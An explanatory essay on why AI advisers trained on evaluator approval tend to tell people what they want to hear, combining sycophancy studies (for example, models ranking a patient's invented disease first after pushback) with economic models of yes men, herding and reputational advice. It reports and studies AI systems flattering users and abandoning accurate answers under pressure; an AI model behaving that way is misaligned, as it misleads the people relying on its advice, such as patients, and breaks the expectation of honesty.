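# Why trained AI advisers tell their evaluators what they want to hear

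## What does it mean for a trained adviser to tell its evaluator what they want to hear?

In AI research, sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse or flatter the user's view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. People have long done the same, as when employees tell managers that a failing project looks promising. Economists have built formal models of why an adviser whose pay or reputation depends on someone's judgment would report what that person already believes.

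A medical conversation gives a simple example of an AI adviser doing this. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, had nine language models play the clinician. Each model read a patient's description of symptoms and ranked five possible diagnoses. In one conversation, Google's Gemma-3-27B ranked the correct disease first. The patient then insisted on having Vorliera syndrome, a nonexistent disease whose name the researchers had generated for the experiment. The patient mentioned no new symptom or test result, but Gemma ranked Vorliera syndrome first in its next answer.

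When the patient proposed an invented disease, Gemma adopted the patient's belief in half of the conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. When the patient proposed a real disease close to the right one, the two newer models still adopted the belief in 15.7% and 10.7% of conversations, respectively. Another language model played the patient, and the case descriptions contained more clinical detail than most patients would give, so real consultations may produce different rates. The design still isolates the effect of the patient's replies, because the medical evidence stays the same throughout.

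### How developers train a chatbot

A chatbot usually goes through three stages of training. In pretraining, developers take a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and adjust them so that the network gets better at predicting the next word in a very large body of text. The network can then continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, people write or select good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the network to predict those answers, after which it responds like an assistant.

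Preference-based training comes last, and exploits the fact that people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Raters, who may be people or models standing in for them, compare answers to the same request. From many such comparisons the developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number as its score. If answers A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers A is

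P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one, and if one answer scores a point higher, the predicted chance that the rater prefers it is about 73%. Developers train the reward model so that its scores fit the choices raters made. The chatbot then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. When the raters are human, this process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Developers also train the chatbot on mathematics or programming problems whose answers a program can check without a rater's opinion.

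The formula has no term for truth, so a correct answer scores higher only to the extent that raters recognised it as correct and preferred it for that. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes RLHF as teaching models to optimise for human approval, which does not necessarily make their answers truthful. Raters may favour agreement, but models may also start tending to agree before any rater is involved.

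### The main kinds

The simplest kind of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system confirming a user's claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Such an answer could also come from ignorance, so *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model correctly answers a neutrally worded version of the question. In the Vorliera case, Gemma's first list of diagnoses provides the same check.

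A model may also answer correctly and then abandon the answer when the user pushes back. This looks like accepting a false claim in the user's opening question, but the two failures respond differently to the same conditions. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with false medical claims, placed either in the opening question or in a challenge to a correct answer. The models gave in 2.5% of the time when the claim came first and 7.0% of the time when it came as a challenge. Fake citations made the claim more effective in the opening question and less effective as a challenge. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the challenge trials include only cases the model first got right. An earlier study of the same kind of question also found more sycophancy when the claim came first, the opposite of this result.

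Pushback can change a model's answer even when the user doesn't propose another one. In the experiment by Manoranjan and colleagues, when a patient expressed doubt without naming a disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65% of conversations on average. The model could agree only with the suggestion that it had been wrong.

The remaining kind concerns the user's conduct or self-image, where there is often no fact to check. The model may side with a user who describes a quarrel, or lavishly praise a user's weak essay. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) traces "social sycophancy" to earlier work that defined it as excessively preserving the user's positive self-image. That work also included subtler behaviour, such as hedging when the user needs clear guidance or accepting a doubtful framing of the problem.

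Research has concentrated on cases where the model's answer can be checked. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 papers by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone and omission. Open agreement with a checkable error appeared in 44 of the papers, while implicit deference to the user's abilities appeared in one. Economic models of advice usually assume that there is a truth to report, so they fit the well-studied cases better than they fit comfort and praise.

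### Politeness, personalisation and reasonable updating

A clinician can be kind to a frightened patient without changing the diagnosis. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) separates kindness from sycophancy with three conditions. An answer is sycophantic if the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the answer moves towards it; and the move damages what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for instance by dropping a needed correction or overstating certainty. Sympathy for the patient's worry isn't sycophantic because it doesn't meet the third condition. Advice on living with Vorliera syndrome meets all three, even if the answer never states outright that the disease is real. Applying the third condition takes judgment, and the rule has so far been tested only in a small pilot of 48 items.

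Personalisation means adapting to the particular user, and it can occur with or without sycophancy. A model that explains a diagnosis to a layperson in simpler words is personalising its answer without being sycophantic. Du and colleagues imagine a user who plans to put all their retirement savings into one cryptocurrency. If the model calls this a great idea, its answer is sycophantic. If it calls the plan a great idea in view of the user's expertise in finance, its answer is also personalised. Personalisation and sycophancy are harder to distinguish on questions of taste or politics. Some tests give the model a description of the user and check whether its answers shift to match, and Batzner and colleagues point out that such tests may mistake personalisation for sycophancy.

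The hardest line to draw is with reasonable updating. Users sometimes know things, and a good adviser should listen. Bayes' rule gives the ideal amount of movement:

odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false).

Suppose an adviser gives a patient a 10% probability of having a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. A specialist who has seen the biopsy then says the patient has it, and would be nine times more likely to say so if it were true than if it were false. The odds become 9 to 9, so the adviser should move to 50%. If the speaker would be equally likely to say so either way, the adviser should stay at 10%. *BASIL* (2025) bases its measures on this comparison to try to separate sycophantic shifts from rational responses to what the user has said.

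Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) acknowledge in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that nobody knows the ratio in ordinary conversation. They propose judging an update by the support available at the time rather than by whether the new answer turns out to be right, since good evidence can mislead and a baseless guess can be correct.

Their results also show that simply counting changed answers can be misleading. When a user suggested an answer that conflicted with the model's own, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus look far less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Half of the suggestions in the test were correct, so some of Opus's apparent independence was reluctance to change its answer even when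 it had good reason to.

### How to measure it

Many tests record only whether the model switched sides. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) object in *Pander Score* that people usually defer only partly. In their example, a boss is convinced that a deal will close. An employee who has met the clients is nearly certain that it won't, but tells the boss that it might not work out, though there is still hope. The employee has moved towards the boss's view without endorsing it.

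Their measure captures such movement. Let v be the probability of a claim that the user's wording conveys, and c the probability that the model's answer conveys. For each claim they fit the line

logit(c) = α + β · logit(v), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and the score is 100 times the average slope β. With a score of 20, a user who moves from neutral to 90% confident would shift an answer from 10% to about 15%. The test leaves out prompts that supply new evidence. Among leading models in August 2026 the scores in conversation ran from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. They were higher, from 17 to 70, when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. Other language models estimate v and c; replacing them changes the size of the scores more than the ranking.

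None of this involves asking people whether an answer seems sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues' main criticism of the field is that the studies they reviewed claimed to measure behaviour that wins human approval, but none measured how people perceived it. They recommend plainer terms such as "agreeableness bias" for work without human judges. The criticism applies more strongly to flattery than to false claims. An answer that confirms an invented disease is wrong however the patient feels about it, but it's hard to say what makes praise excessive without asking anyone who hears it.

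Several later studies do consult people. Rehani and colleagues had 877 participants read conversations and rate the chatbot, and found three components of perceived sycophancy: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Obsequiousness was associated with unfavourable views of the chatbot, excitement with favourable views, and uncritical agreement with mixed views. These participants were observers, though, and the person being flattered may see it differently. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) treated validation as a matter of degree and found that trust rose with validation up to a point, then fell. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used both text analysis and participants' perceptions to check that its sycophantic chatbot behaved as intended. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*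 (2026) compares benchmark results with users' own experience of the same assistants, because people who say they want truthfulness may not prefer it in an actual conversation.

Experts also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 of them, and 94% considered it a significant problem. Their average ratings of 24 behaviours were very stable, but any two experts were likely to differ a good deal on a particular behaviour. Most recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic, while deference in tone scored close to neutral. Benchmark results vary with the behaviour tested too. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests factual rebuttals and the least sycophantic on one that tests social validation. A single sycophancy score therefore means little unless one knows which behaviour the test measured.

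### The parts of an advice model

The word "sycophant" implies a motive. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to the word for this reason, arguing that a human sycophant seeks advantage, while language models have no interests to advance. Ye and colleagues use the term for a pattern in outputs and assume nothing about intent. An economic model of advice can likewise be read as describing which reports earn reward, whether the adviser knowingly pursues that reward or training has only made the rewarded reports more likely.

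Such a model has few parts. The employee with the doubtful deal and the chatbot with the insistent patient supply an example of each.

| Part | The employee and the deal | The chatbot and the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Whether the deal will close | The disease that the patient has |
| Signal: the adviser's private, imperfect evidence | What the employee learned from the clients | What the model can infer from the symptoms |
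| Evaluator's prior: the belief held before hearing the advice | The boss's conviction that it will close | The patient's belief in Vorliera syndrome |
| Report | "There is still hope" | The ranked list of diagnoses |
| Evaluator | The boss | The patient in the conversation, a rater in training |
| Reward | Pay, promotion, reputation | The reward model's score, in training only |

The adviser also has a prior, such as knowledge of how common each disease is, and combines it with the signal to reach its own best judgment. Conformity is how far the report moves from that judgment towards the evaluator's belief. If the employee privately puts the chance of a deal at 5% and the boss puts it at 90%, a report that suggests 30% is conformist even though it still leans towards failure. An economist can at least imagine the private judgment behind a person's report, but for a language model, researchers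 usually use its answer to a neutral question as a stand-in. The less neutral the question is, the less reliable the stand-in.

The cases differ most in the last two rows of the table. The boss who hears the forecast also decides the promotion, but the patient has no similar power over the model, because an ordinary conversation doesn't change the model's weights. Any reward came earlier, from raters who had probably never met the patient and who may have been judging answers to other people's questions. The roles sometimes overlap, as when a company trains on its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When they don't, a rater may not share the belief that a request expresses. To produce Gemma's second answer, preference-based training would have to reward agreement with whatever view the request contains, which is broader than pleasing one particular judge.

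## Why do advisers echo a boss who can judge them only by the boss's own opinion?

A boss often never learns whether advice was right. A firm that chooses one price for a new product sees how the product sells at that price, but never learns which price would have been best. By contrast, an employee who softens bad news about a deal risks being found out, because the deal will soon close or collapse. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models advice that the boss can't check against results, and shows that workers may conform to a supervisor's opinion even if the supervisor doesn't enjoy flattery. They conform because the firm needs to give them a reason to work hard, and it can judge their work only by comparing it with the supervisor's opinion.

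### How pay for effort becomes pay for agreement

In the model, a worker (the adviser) advises a manager (the evaluator) about an unknown quantity, such as the best price. More effort gives the worker a more accurate signal, but the manager can't observe the effort or the signal. A worker on a fixed wage has no financial reason to make the effort, so the firm has to tie pay to something that effort improves.

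The firm can't base pay on accuracy, which would be the natural choice, because the truth never comes out. But the manager has a rough estimate of her own, which is usually near the truth. A careful worker's report is usually near the truth too, so careful workers tend to land closer to her estimate than careless ones. The firm can therefore encourage effort by paying more when the report is close to the manager's estimate.

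This works well if the worker knows nothing about the manager's opinion. His best guess of her estimate is then the same as his best guess of the truth, so he does best by reporting honestly. But workers usually have some idea of what their managers think. In the model, as *Optimal Incentive Contracts for Experts* (Köhler, 2004) summarises it, the worker receives one signal about the truth and another about the manager's opinion, and his report leans towards her opinion. A chatbot may get a similar hint about its raters' opinions from the user's message, if raters tend to share the views that users express.

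The worker's incentive to echo the manager depends on the truth staying hidden. De Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013), in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, study a similar worker and manager, but the worker's reward depends on the truth. A drug company, for instance, learns from clinical trials whether it designed a drug well. The worker gains when the manager's final estimate is close enough to the true value, so he has no reason to slant his report towards her opinion. If he knows her opinion, he may still work less, because his own findings then change the final estimate less.

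### A worked example

Suppose a worker and a manager want to know the best price for a product in dollars. They start with a flat prior, considering every price equally likely. The worker's research gives him an estimate with a noise variance, or average squared error, of 1. The manager's estimate is rougher, with noise variance 4. The worker also gets a hint of her estimate, with further noise of variance 1. All the errors are independent and normally distributed. The worker's pay falls with the squared distance between his report and the manager's estimate.

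The best way to combine independent pieces of evidence is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its noise variance. As evidence about the best price, the worker's signal has variance 1. The hint has variance 5, because it contains the manager's error as well as its own. The precisions are 1 and 1/5, so

best estimate of the truth = 5/6 × signal + 1/6 × hint.

To predict the manager's estimate, the worker has to weight the same evidence differently. The hint misses her estimate by only its own noise, with variance 1. The signal misses it by the worker's error plus the manager's error, with variance 5. The weights therefore swap:

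best-paid report = 1/6 × signal + 5/6 × hint.

If the worker's research suggests $10 and the hint is $4, his honest report would be $9, but reporting $5 would earn him the most on average. In Prendergast's original set-up, the firm pays the worker if his report is close enough to the manager's estimate, instead of reducing his pay gradually as the gap grows. His best report would still be $5, because his beliefs about her estimate form a symmetric bell curve centred on $5.

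The hint also weakens the worker's reason to do research. Suppose extra effort would reduce the noise variance of his signal from 2 to 1. Without the hint, this would reduce the expected squared distance between his report and the manager's estimate from 6 to 5. With the hint, the same effort would reduce it only from 0.857 to 0.833, so the firm would have to pay 42 times as much for each unit of closeness to give him the same reason to work.

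The worker would do better to study the manager. *Why Yes Men*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, extends the model to workers who can put effort into learning what the boss thinks, and points out that this effort is wasted if the boss wants a good estimate. In the example, halving the noise variance of the worker's hint about the manager's estimate improves his expected closeness to that estimate 25 times as much as halving the noise variance of his own signal. A better hint gives the manager no new information, because she already knows her own estimate.

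### Why the manager can't undo the slant

The manager may know that the worker is slanting his report. Even if she also knows the weights he uses, she can't work backwards to his signal, because he gives her one number that mixes two things she can't see, the signal and the hint. A report of $5 could come from a signal of $10 and a hint of $4, or from a signal of $0 and a hint of $6.

Her own estimate helps a little, because she knows roughly what the hint must have been. Multiplying the report by 6 and subtracting 5 times her estimate gives

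signal + 5 × (error in the hint).

Suppose her estimate was $5, so the hint of $4 was a dollar too low. She receives a report of $5 and calculates that the worker's signal was also $5, when it was $10. Undoing the slant has multiplied the hint's $1 error by five. The recovered signal has a noise variance of 26, compared with 1 for the worker's original signal.

The damage is clearer from how uncertain the manager remains after combining what she hears with her own estimate:

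| What the manager hears | Amount, for a signal of $10 and a hint of $4 | Error variance that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 4.00 |
| The best-paid report | $5 | 3.47 |
| The worker's honest best estimate | $9 | 0.83 |
| The worker's signal alone | $10 | 0.80 |

An honest worker removes almost four-fifths of the manager's uncertainty, while a worker with the same evidence who reports what pays best removes about an eighth. The manager could also easily overestimate how much she has learned, because the slanted report will usually be close to her own view and look like independent support for it.

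### Why a firm may prefer weak incentives

A firm can restore honesty by paying a fixed wage. The worker then gains nothing from agreeing with the manager, and by assumption, people in the model tell the truth when they gain nothing from lying. But the worker also gains nothing from working hard, so his signal will be less accurate. According to Köhler's summary, the firm prefers the fixed wage when the worker's desire to conform is strong enough, because an unbiased report is then worth more than a precise one.

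Suppose the worker in the example earns a fixed wage and does so little research that his signal has noise variance 4 instead of 1. If he reports it honestly, the manager's error variance falls to 2, well below the 3.47 she gets from a hard-working yes man. The noise variance could rise to 26 before his report became less useful than the yes man's.

Economists often explain flat wages by workers' dislike of risk. Firms protect workers from pay that varies with luck, even though the workers then put in less effort. Prendergast's explanation doesn't depend on that dislike, since conformity causes inefficiency even when workers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average pay.

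Weakening the incentive makes the worker's report more honest only if he has some other reason to be accurate. In the example, the best-paid report is $5 however large the bonus is, so a smaller bonus reduces his effort without making his report more honest. The slant disappears only when the bonus reaches zero. If he also dislikes lying, a smaller bonus does help. Suppose his discomfort grows with the squared distance between his report and his honest estimate. He reports $7 if he weighs the bonus and this discomfort equally, and $8.20 if the bonus counts for only a quarter as much.

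Cummins and Nyman (2013) study a tournament in which employees collect information for an investment decision and compete for a reward. Competition can turn them into yes men who agree too much with preconceived notions. In response, the firm may cut the incentive, and with it the employees' effort, to zero, or raise both above the efficient level. The problem is smaller with individual contracts than with a tournament.

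Prendergast concludes that conformity probably also leads to more centralised decision-making. The example suggests one reason. If an honest worker set the price himself at his best estimate, the error variance would be 0.83, compared with 4 if the manager set it alone, so the firm would gain a great deal by delegating. But if the worker expects to be paid for being close to the manager's opinion, he will choose the price he thinks she would choose, and the error variance will be 3.5. That is barely better than letting her decide alone, so even a small drawback to involving him would be enough to keep the decision with her.

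### Ewerhart and Schmitz's reply

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a better contract can secure both effort and honesty, even though the firm in Prendergast's model seems to have to choose between them. With these "integrity contracts", the firm reaches what economists call the first best, the result it would get if it could observe the worker's effort and information directly.

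A simple contract makes this possible in the pricing example. The slant arises because the worker's one number has to both inform the manager about the best price and predict her opinion. The firm can separate the two tasks by having the worker state both his signal and his hint. It then pays him according to how close 1/6 of the signal plus 5/6 of the hint is to the manager's estimate.

A worker who truthfully reports $10 and $4 gets a calculated prediction of $5, the best prediction he could make. He can't earn more by moving his reported signal towards the manager's view, because the calculation already makes that adjustment. The manager learns that the worker's research pointed to $10 and can use that figure to set the price. The employee with the doubtful deal would likewise tell the boss that the evidence from the clients suggests a 5% chance, and add that the boss seems to think it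 is about 90%.

The contract still rewards effort, because a more accurate signal helps the worker predict the boss's opinion. It helps only a little, so the bonus has to be very sensitive to how close his report is to that opinion. If the worker is risk-neutral and can afford occasional large losses, the firm can raise this sensitivity until he puts in the right amount of effort, and adjust his base pay so that on average he earns just enough to accept the job.

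Under this contract, no lie pays the worker more than the truth, but some lies pay the same. He could also state a signal of $0 and a hint of $6, which give the same prediction of $5 and therefore the same pay. No rule that ties pay only to his statements and the manager's estimate can fix this in the example. Someone with a signal of $10 and a hint of $4 has the same beliefs about her estimate as someone with a signal of $0 and a hint of $6, so any payment rule that makes a statement attractive to one makes it equally attractive to the other. Like the fixed wage, the contract assumes that people tell the truth when they gain nothing from lying. Its advantage over the fixed wage is that it also pays for effort.

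### What the firm must know

To write the contract, the firm needs to know how noisy each piece of evidence is. Suppose it wrongly believes that the hint has noise variance 5 when the true figure is 1. It would then give the signal and the hint equal weight. If the worker honestly reported a signal of $10 and a hint of $4, the prediction would be $7, but he would still expect the manager's estimate to be around $5. He can correct the prediction by reporting the hint truthfully and claiming that his signal was $6. The firm's mistake thus gives him a reason to slant his report again, under a contract meant to prevent it.

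Köhler works out a related contract in full for cases where nobody can verify the truth. The manager in this model has no private opinion, so the firm hires two experts and uses each one's report to judge the other's. They share a prior with mean μ and precision ν. If expert i reports m and the other's signal has precision τ, expert i receives a payment only if the other expert's report is

m + ν(m − μ)/τ,

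or, in practice, within a small interval around it. This figure is further from the prior mean than expert i's own report, so the experts usually earn nothing by agreeing. The payment also grows rapidly as the report moves away from the prior. Without this increase, an expert with an unusual signal would move the report towards the prior to improve the chance of a match.

With μ = 0 and both precisions equal to 1, an expert whose signal is 2 should report 2, and is paid if the other reports about 4. If the prior is really twice as precise as the firm thinks and nothing else changes, the best-paid report for a signal of 2 falls to 1, even if the other expert is honest. The firm also needs to know how burdensome the experts find effort, which it uses to work out how precise their signals will be. Köhler leaves out collusion between the experts, although the contract makes it harder because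 at most one of them normally gets paid.

Real firms rarely have this much information about their advisers' evidence. In *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, Glover notes that even simple models of an employer and one agent can produce complicated optimal contracts, and looks for theories that better explain the institutions people use. An integrity contract may therefore be possible in principle, but firms may not want to rely on it.

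Some advice problems can't be solved without a loss to the firm. *On young Turks and yes men* (Häfner and Taylor, 2022) considers an agent who advises on how much to invest in a project. Here too, giving the agent a reason to do research also creates a reason to misreport the findings. The agent wants to exaggerate the size of the findings when the project's costs are high and understate it when costs are low, without changing their direction. The investor does best by committing to ignore extreme recommendations about high-cost projects and mild ones about low-cost projects. This limits the agent's gain from misreporting, but the investor loses some advice.

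### What the firm must be able to promise

A contract that depends on the manager's estimate also works only if she reports it honestly. If she pays the worker from her own budget, she has a reason to misreport it. Sebald and Walzl describe this as a general problem with subjective evaluations, since an employer can claim that performance was poor in order to pay less. Workers who expect this will make too little effort unless the employer can credibly commit to a fair appraisal. In the pricing example, the manager could wait for the worker's statements and then announce an estimate far from the calculated prediction. She could prevent this by recording her estimate with a third party before she sees the statements.

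In a larger firm, the manager usually spends the owner's money. *Middle Managers and Performance Evaluations* (2023) examines a manager who doesn't bear the wage bill and cares only about giving the worker strong incentives. However detailed the owner's rating scale is, this manager will use only the highest-paying and lowest-paying ratings, so the owner can do no better than a scale with two ratings. A contract that needs fine distinctions between degrees of closeness would not work with such a manager.

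In Prendergast's model, the manager would want to hide her opinion until the worker has reported, but *Why Yes Men* points out that real bosses with yes men often make their opinions clear. It suggests that these bosses have bosses of their own, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. Such a boss benefits from conformity and has little reason to adopt a contract that exposes disagreement. Closer supervision of the boss may not solve this, since Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, warn that monitoring supervisors' decisions can also create yes men.

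Ewerhart and Schmitz's reply therefore succeeds against the strongest version of Prendergast's claim. A firm that can judge a worker only by a manager's opinion doesn't have to accept a slanted report to get effort from the worker. But honesty then depends on the firm's knowledge of the evidence and on the good faith of whoever supplies the opinion. The reply also works only if the worker gets the hint without effort. If he can choose what to study, the contract in the pricing example still makes studying the manager far more profitable than studying the market, even when he truthfully reports everything he finds.

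The worker must also have no outside reason to misrepresent what he knows. Köhler considers a firm that doesn't know how hard an expert finds the work, and so can't tell how precise the expert's signal is. The firm could also ask the expert how precise the signal is and make pay independent of the answer, so that the contract gives the expert no reason to lie about it. This can fail if an expert who finds the work hard would benefit enough from passing for one who finds it easy, as people who hope to be hired again often would.

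## Why does an adviser who wants to look competent shade its advice even when the truth comes out?

Once a doubtful deal has closed or collapsed, the boss can check what the employee told her, and a contract could pay him for accuracy. But many advisers have no such contract. They want bosses, clients and future employers to think they are good at their work, because that is how they win promotions and new business. Economists call this motive "career concerns". In their models, it can lead an adviser to hold back evidence even when the truth comes out and the evaluator does not want to hear her own opinion repeated.

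### From effort to herding

The basic model comes from Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which first circulated in 1982. Employers infer a manager's ability from results, so a manager may work hard even without a bonus. The same motive can distort decisions. If abler managers have better information about an investment, for example, a manager may refuse to invest because the result would lead employers to reassess his ability. Holmström concludes that career motives can help or harm, depending on how closely the manager's reputational returns match the firm's financial returns. Heinsalu (2018) corrected some of the mathematics in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

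Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, applied the idea to managers who invest one after another. Each manager is either smart, with informative evidence about whether the investment will pay, or dumb, with evidence that is just noise. Nobody, including the manager himself, knows which kind he is. The second manager sees what the first did and may copy it, ignoring his own evidence. This wastes information but protects his reputation. Scharfstein and Stein thought that such herding required smart managers to make similar mistakes. If they do, two managers who disagree are more likely to be dumb, so disagreement itself looks bad. Later work showed that an adviser can have a reason to suppress evidence even without a colleague to copy.

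### How the evaluator judges the adviser

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study a single adviser and a single evaluator. Events happen in this order:

1. The adviser receives a signal about the truth. Abler advisers receive more accurate signals, but neither side knows how able this adviser is.
2. The adviser makes a report, and can't prove what the signal was.
3. The evaluator learns the truth.
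4. The evaluator compares the report with the truth and revises her opinion of the adviser's ability.

The adviser in this model cares only about the evaluator's opinion of its competence, not about what she decides to do. Its report is what economists call "cheap talk", because making the report doesn't directly reduce the adviser's reward, whatever it says. The report also doesn't affect what the evaluator learns later.

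She revises her opinion with Bayes' rule:

P(able | report, truth) = P(able) × P(report | truth, able) / P(report | truth).

To use the formula, the evaluator needs a view about how the adviser turns signals into reports. A report of good news reveals a good signal if the adviser gives it only after seeing one, but it reveals nothing if he gives it every time. In equilibrium, her view is correct and the adviser can't do better by reporting differently, given that view. We can therefore test whether honesty is an equilibrium by assuming she expects it and checking whether the adviser would gain by misreporting.

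### When the answer is yes or no

Suppose the deal will either close or collapse, and the employee gets a signal that predicts which. His ability t runs from 0 to 1, and his signal is right with probability (1 + t)/2, so it is right half the time at ability 0 and always right at ability 1. If his expected ability is E, the overall probability that the signal is right is (1 + E)/2.

Suppose an employee is equally likely to have ability 0.8, which makes his signals 90% accurate, or ability 0, which makes them 50% accurate. His expected ability is 0.4, and his signal is 70% accurate on average. His boss assumes that he reports whatever his signal shows. He wants his report to prove right because she would then raise the probability that he has the higher ability from 50% to 64%. If it proved wrong, she would lower it to 17%.

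Everyone starts out thinking that the deal has an 80% chance of closing, but his signal points to collapse. By Bayes' rule,

odds of closing = 80/20 × 30/70 = 12/7,

which is a probability of about 63%. The bad signal has shaken his confidence, but he still thinks that the deal will probably close. If he predicts that it will, the boss will on average end up giving him a 47% chance of being able. If he reports the bad signal, the figure is 34%. So he predicts that the deal will close, as he would have done after a good signal.

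The general rule follows from the same calculation. A contrary signal changes the adviser's mind about the likelier outcome only if the signal is more reliable than the prior. Honest reporting is possible when

(1 − E)/2 ≤ prior ≤ (1 + E)/2,

so this employee can be honest only if the initial chance of closing lies between 30% and 70%. Beyond those limits his reports convey nothing. The boss knows that he would predict the expected outcome in any case, so she ignores the prediction and leaves her opinion of him at 50%. He gains no reputation on average from suppressing the signal. He suppresses it because honesty would cost him reputation if she believed him.

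The employee sincerely believes "It will close" is the most likely outcome. But he leaves out his evidence, which pointed the other way and would have lowered the boss's estimate from 80% to 63%. An honest report of favorable evidence would have raised it to 90%. If she would go ahead at 63% as readily as at 90%, she loses nothing. But if she plans to hire staff for the new client only when the chance is above 70%, the missing evidence would have changed her decision.

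A prior inside the limits allows honesty but doesn't guarantee it. When the deal has a 60% chance of closing, the model has three equilibria. In one, the employee is honest and the boss believes him. In another, she ignores his reports, so he has no reason to make them informative. In the third, he always reports good signals but reports bad ones only two-thirds of the time. Which one occurs depends on what each expects of the other.

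The limits also explain why managers copy one another. Suppose a second employee of the same expected ability reports after the first, and the deal starts with a 60% chance of closing. If the first honestly reports a good signal, the chance rises to 78%. That is above the second employee's limit of 70%, so he predicts success whatever his own evidence shows. If the chance had started at exactly 50%, the first report would have raised it to 70%, and the second employee would have been indifferent between honesty and copying. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, point out that Scharfstein and Stein had assumed this special case, which is why herding seemed to require smart managers to make similar mistakes. With any other starting point, herding can occur without such mistakes, and in a long enough line of advisers it is certain to begin.

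A better reputation should make an adviser bolder, because a higher expected ability E widens the range of priors for which it can be honest. An employee with expected ability 0.8 can be honest for priors between 10% and 90%. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* reaches a similar conclusion with its own model of firms, in which decision makers with a high reputation are less likely to follow the herd, partly because they have more confidence in their own evidence. Herding is more likely when experts' signals are highly correlated, so Scharfstein and Stein were right that correlation matters, though herding can happen without it.

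### Why reports bend towards the expected answer

A yes-or-no question makes honesty unusually easy because the adviser can't tell a small lie. He must report his signal or its opposite. If he can report any number, he may benefit from even a slight adjustment.

Suppose the boss wants to know how much the deal will earn. The general expectation is $4 million, with a standard deviation of $3 million. The employee's evidence has errors of the same size, averaged over the abilities he might have, and both the earnings and the errors follow bell curves. His evidence points to $10 million. Since it is as reliable as the general expectation, his best estimate is halfway between them, at $7 million.

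If the boss expects the employee to report the evidence itself, she will think he is more competent the closer his figure is to the actual earnings. He expects earnings of around $7 million, so he does best to claim that his evidence pointed to $7 million. She doesn't know that he has already adjusted his figure toward the general expectation, so she adjusts it again and arrives at $5.5 million. He shades his report because extreme evidence is more likely to come from a poor source, and he doesn't want to look like one.

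The boss could try to correct for this. If she expects him to move halfway towards $4 million, she can double his report's distance from $4 million and recover the $10 million. But if he anticipates her correction, he would report $5.5 million so that she arrives at $7 million. Unlike the manager in Prendergast's model, this boss could undo any fixed slant, but each time she allows for one, the employee wants to shade his report further.

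Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the problem is general. For nearly all priors and nearly all ways of valuing reputation, an adviser with a continuous range of signals can't report them fully and honestly in equilibrium. Their condition for the direction of the lie is a covariance. Let v(t) be the value to the adviser of being thought to have ability t, and f the probability density of the signal s given the truth x, with or without a given ability t. If the evaluator expects honesty, the gain from raising the report slightly above s is

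cov[v(t), ∂ln f(s | x, t)/∂s − ∂ln f(s | x)/∂s],

calculated over the abilities and truths that remain possible after signal s. In words, the adviser gains by raising the report if a higher signal would be more typical of able advisers than of advisers in general. Nothing in the formula requires the lie to point towards the prior. It does so in their main examples, including every case in which able advisers' signals fall closer to the truth and the prior has a single symmetrical peak.

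An adviser who wants to look competent still reports honestly in two special cases. In the first, his signal is either exactly right or pure noise. When the possible answers form a continuous range, only the one he observed has any real chance of being exactly right, so changing it can't make him look more competent. In the second, the prior is flat, as in the pricing example, so there is no expected answer to move towards.

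### Why only coarse information survives

Although the employee can't credibly report $10 million, he can credibly report that the deal will earn more than expected. The boss then knows only that the employee's evidence pointed to more than $4 million. An employee with strong evidence for high earnings is willing to report "more" because he expects the result to prove him right. One whose evidence pointed to exactly $4 million would be indifferent between "more" and "less". No employee wants to change his report, so this two-part report is an equilibrium.

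The boss can't tell strong evidence from weak. When she hears "more than expected", she raises her estimate to about $5.7 million, whether the adviser's evidence pointed to $5 million or $10 million. Her uncertainty, measured as error variance in squared millions of dollars, falls from 9 to 6.1. An honest report would have reduced it to 4.5, so she gets a little under two-thirds of the possible reduction.

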